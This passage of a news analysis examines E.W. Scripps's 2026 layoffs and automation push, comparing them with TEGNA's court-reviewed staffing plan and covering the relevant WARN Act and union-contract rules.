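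Nunley has sometimes moved quickly in this case. He changed the restraining order 10 days after the companies asked him to, and he ruled on TEGNA's board 15 days after the plaintiffs filed their motion. The staffing request may take longer because it could require evidence from many stations. A decision in mid-January would leave TEGNA about 11 weeks to meet the March target.

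## Scripps: similar cuts without a court order

While TEGNA waits for Nunley's answer, the E.W. Scripps Company has cut nearly a fifth of its workforce in a single year. Scripps, based in Cincinnati, is similar in size to TEGNA, with about 60 local stations in more than 40 markets, and is also automating newscast production. On October 27, 2026, it announced that it was eliminating 431 positions and creating more than 100 new ones. Scripps didn't need a judge's permission because it isn't under a hold-separate order.

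### The plan behind the cuts

Scripps launched a three-year "transformation plan" in February. *Scripps launches transformation plan expected to yield $125-150 million* (Micheli, 2026) reports that the company aims to add $125 million to $150 million to its annual earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA) by 2028. The increase is supposed to come from lower costs and new revenue, with help from AI and automation. Adam Symson, the chief executive, said he wanted the cost structure Scripps would have if it started today. He also said that AI would relieve journalists of administrative tasks and not replace them, according to CNBC's *Scripps launches cost cutting, AI integration*.

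On the August 7 call recorded in the *Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Scripps's chief financial officer, Jason Combs, said the company would be saving at a rate of $100 million a year by the end of December, a third more than he had forecast in the spring. He expected the restructuring to cost $40 million to $50 million in cash.

Scripps had financial reasons to hurry. Its net debt was $2.2 billion, or 4.9 times its annual earnings as its lenders calculate them, although Combs said none of it was due soon. In *Scripps' Digital First Approach Brings Increased Focus on AI in the Newsroom* (Butts, 2026), Dean Littleton, who runs the company's stations and national networks, said the stations' core revenue, which excludes political advertising, was 30 to 50 percent lower than 20 years ago.

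### Who lost their jobs

Scripps cut jobs in several rounds, the largest in October. On August 4 it told 268 employees that they would lose their jobs. Three days later, Symson said the company had eliminated 432 filled jobs and 126 vacancies since January, 12 percent of its total. In September it cut 27 local management and sales leadership roles (Butts, 2026, *Scripps Announces More Layoffs*).

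In *Scripps says layoffs done for now, touts higher political ad forecast* (Keys, 2026), The Desk put the cuts at nearly 20 percent of the workforce Scripps had at the start of the year. That figure must cover all of 2026. If 558 positions were 12 percent of the total, Scripps began the year with about 4,650, and the 431 it cut in October were only about 9 percent of them. Adding the filled jobs it cut earlier brings the total to about 19 percent.

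Keys reported in *Scripps confirms pink slips affecting nearly 270 workers* (2026) that the August layoffs ranged from newsroom production to local advertising sales. The October round reached nearly every station. Keys's sources said Scripps sent layoff notices to some non-union employees in information technology and broadcast engineering, and offered buyouts to unionized reporters, photographers and graphic designers.

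The new jobs include local reporting positions and "community connection" roles, which involve building relationships and partnerships in a station's area. Symson hoped to fill as many as possible with people whose jobs the company was cutting, according to *Scripps Layoffs Continue With 431 Cuts as CEO Promises 100 New Jobs* (Seitz, 2026). Moving into one of these jobs would be easier for a reporter than for a broadcast engineer.

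### How much of this is automation

Keys's sources connected the October cuts to a push for automated newscasts, and other evidence supports them. In late July, while managers were preparing the August layoffs, many stations held "readiness meetings" about automation in production, newsgathering and sales. Symson came close to confirming the link in his August memo to employees, which RBR+TVBR's *Organizational Changes Tied To 'Refounding Scripps' Cut Jobs* (2026) quotes at length. He wrote that Scripps had invested since 2023 in automated workflows that let it "allocate fewer resources to production tasks" and more to reporting.

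But Scripps made several other changes at the same time. The table below sorts them by their main cause.

| Change | Jobs affected | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Automated newscast production | Production staff | Automation |
| Streams without anchors in about a dozen markets | Anchors, and probably some control-room crews | A new program format, which automation makes easier |
| A central hub for digital production and regional teams for copy editing | Web producers and copy editors | Centralization |
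| A smaller, shared marketing and commercial production operation | Marketing and commercial production staff | Centralization, with some help from technology |
| Combined operations in Colorado Springs and Twin Falls | Probably newsroom and other station staff | Consolidation after Scripps acquired stations |
| A new regional leadership structure | 27 managers and sales leaders | Restructuring |

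Only the last row has a number. Scripps hasn't published a breakdown of the other cuts by cause or job title, so nobody outside the company can calculate how many of the 431 positions it eliminated because of automation. The word "technical" in the coverage doesn't show whether automation was the cause either. It could refer to broadcast engineers, who, unlike technical directors, maintain a station's equipment. Scripps could need fewer engineers because of new software, or because it reorganized its technology department in August.

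Symson credits AI systems that Scripps employees designed, but he doesn't name them. The coverage doesn't appear to identify the software that runs the company's control rooms either, and there is no public evidence that it is Cuez.

At Scripps, it is hard to separate the job losses caused by automation from those caused by a change of format. *Anchors Away at Scripps* (Korach, 2026) describes how the company replaced live morning and evening news at WMAR in Baltimore with a rolling stream of prerecorded stories separated by graphics. Software can play the stories in order, which removes much of the work of a live control room. But the anchors lost their jobs because Scripps chose a format without them. A station could automate its switcher and keep its anchors, as TEGNA did at KENS.

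The consolidation in Colorado Springs and Twin Falls is more relevant to the lawsuit against Nexstar than to Cuez. Symson wrote that owning two stations in a market lets Scripps cover more of it instead of "competing for the same finite resources and the same set of stories". The states suing Nexstar want to protect that competition and could cite his memo as evidence that companies that own two stations in a market merge their newsrooms, although Symson says the change will deepen local coverage.

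### Symson's defense

Symson argues that audiences have moved to streaming and social media, and that stations organized around the evening newscast spend too much on production and too little on reporting. Scripps is therefore launching 24-hour local news streams and assigning more reporters to particular neighborhoods. Symson told analysts the job cuts were "financially necessary", and that other broadcasters were responding to the same pressure "with cuts alone".

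In October, Symson offered some early results, which Keys (2026) examined in *Scripps CEO defends layoffs, newsroom restructuring*. Viewing hours on the streams had risen 23 percent, and viewers were watching news programs for 10 minutes longer. In Tallahassee, Green Bay, Tucson and Waco, viewing hours had grown by an average of nearly 70 percent after eight weeks. He acknowledged that the audiences had been small to begin with, and said the streams hadn't reduced the stations' traditional television audience.

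Keys called the evidence cherry-picked and couldn't verify the figures. Even if the figures are correct, they don't show that automation caused the growth. Many of the stations had previously filled their streams with Scripps News, the company's national network, and local viewers might well prefer local news however a station produces it. The eight weeks also fell in the run-up to the midterm elections, when people tend to watch more news.

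The figures don't show whether Scripps is moving money from production to reporting, which is Symson's main claim. A count of reporters in the field before and after the changes would be better evidence, but Scripps doesn't appear to have published one. The buyout offers to reporters and photographers are evidence against the claim, unless the company replaces those who accept.

The financial argument is stronger, although Scripps made money in the third quarter. It took in $82.6 million in political advertising that quarter, Keys reported in *Scripps sees profitable Q3 following political ad surge* (2026). Most of that money disappears after an election, so one good quarter doesn't show that Scripps could afford its old workforce in 2027. Investors seemed to agree with Symson in August, when the company's shares rose more than 20 percent on the day of the earnings call, according to TheWrap's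 *E.W. Scripps to Become an 'AI-Powered Broadcast Journalism Company' After Sweeping Layoffs* (2026).

### What employees and other critics say

Most of the public criticism has come from individual current and former employees rather than their unions. One told Korach that getting rid of the faces viewers know best to build "connection" felt "totally backward". Megan Pringle, a former WMAR reporter, wrote that the producers, photographers, editors and directors who make local news would lose their jobs along with the anchors. Several current employees told Korach that Pringle had said what they were reluctant to say publicly.

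Other critics asked what a station without anchors would do in an emergency. Scripps replied that stations can interrupt the stream with live coverage, and that anchors will stay in many of its medium and large markets. The reply is convincing only if a station still has people who can put a live program on air at short notice.

Employees also worry about AI in the newsroom. Scripps's guidelines "generally" prohibit generative AI for writing scripts and articles, and Korach points out that the word leaves room for exceptions. This issue is separate from control-room automation, but the two are easy to confuse because Symson uses "AI" and "automation" together when he describes the plan.

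FTVLive's *Here is the Scripps Spin on Putting People Out Of Work* (2026) printed an email in which Lyn Plantinga, who oversees the local stations, told employees that most of the staffing changes were behind them. Symson, however, expects further cuts during the three-year plan, on a smaller scale than in 2026.

### What the law requires

Most American employees work "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them at any time for almost any reason that isn't discriminatory or otherwise illegal. An employer doesn't have to prove that a layoff is necessary or that a machine can do the job. The two main constraints on a company like Scripps are union contracts and the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act.

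The WARN Act requires companies with at least 100 full-time employees to give 60 days' written notice to the workers or their union, the state and the local government. A layoff requires notice if it affects at least 500 people at a single site, or at least 50 people who make up at least a third of the site's full-time staff. Closing a site or a whole department also requires notice if at least 50 people lose their jobs.

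Local stations rarely reach those numbers. If Scripps had spread its 431 cuts evenly over 60 stations, each would have lost about seven people. The law adds together smaller layoffs at the same site within 90 days, unless the employer shows they had separate causes, and Scripps announced its August and October rounds 84 days apart. The two rounds combined still average fewer than 12 people per station. The company's headquarters or a large shared office could be an exception.

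When the WARN Act does apply, it delays layoffs but can't stop them. An employer that gives too little notice can owe each worker up to 60 days of pay and benefits. Scripps filed a WARN notice in 2024, when it shrank Scripps News to a staff of 50, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. In a letter described by The Desk (2024), the company listed the jobs it was cutting, including four technical directors, and said the employees would stop work on November 15 but be paid through the end of the year. No comparable list is public for the much larger cuts of 2026.

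Some states have stricter notice rules. New York, where Scripps cut jobs in August, requires 90 days' notice and can apply its rule to layoffs of as few as 25 people. The state also asks employers on its notice form whether automation is one of the reasons for the layoff.

Union contracts gave some Scripps employees more protection than the WARN Act did. Keys's sources said unionized employees received buyout offers instead of layoff notices because of the terms of their contracts. A contract can, for example, require the company to ask for volunteers before it lays anyone off. An employee can refuse a buyout, though the company may be able to lay people off later if too few accept. Federal law also gives workers aged 40 and over at least 45 days to consider a group buyout that requires them to give up age-discrimination claims.

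### How TEGNA's plan compares

Scripps and TEGNA both present their cuts as a move from production to content. Scripps is cutting about four jobs for each one it creates. At the same ratio, TEGNA would create about 42 content jobs, though the actual number could differ.

TEGNA's employees have had more warning than Scripps's did. A Scripps executive accidentally mentioned the August layoffs on a conference call a few days early, and by the end of the month WMAR's anchors had posted a farewell video. In October, Scripps announced the cuts and began sending notices on the same day. TEGNA's technical directors learned of the plan while it still needed a judge's approval, which gives them time to look for other work. They also have to wait without knowing whether it will be approved, and some may leave before Nunley decides.

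The biggest difference is who can object to the cuts. DirecTV and 13 states can oppose TEGNA's layoffs in court. DirecTV had no say in Scripps's staffing levels, although it lost Scripps's stations for nearly six weeks in the summer of 2026 during a fee dispute. Scripps's managers had to satisfy their board and the family that controls the company. Technical directors don't have a vote at either company, although those in a union can object under their contract.

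TEGNA could also cite Scripps, a broadcaster of similar size that cut nearly a fifth of its staff without a merger, as evidence that the 2025 staffing level is out of date. The plaintiffs could answer that Scripps had its own reasons, including its debt, its struggling national networks and the stations it had just acquired. Scripps's cuts don't show when TEGNA approved its own.

### Job losses across the media and from AI

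Broadcasters were cutting jobs well before these plans. The media industry lost nearly 15,000 jobs in 2024, according to TheWrap's *Scripps Hit by Layoffs at Local Stations as Media Cuts Continue* (2025). In March 2026, CBS News was expected to cut about 6 percent of its roughly 1,000 employees while its parent company prepared for a merger, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *CBS News Radio is shutting down* (2026). Neither figure separates cuts caused by automation from other cuts.

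Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 US layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026 that companies attributed to AI, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Such a count depends on how employers explain their cuts. TEGNA's cuts might not be included, because Cuez can replace a technical director without using AI. Some of the Scripps cuts might be, even where the main cause was a merged newsroom or a regional copy desk, because Symson has described the whole overhaul as a move toward an "AI-powered" company.
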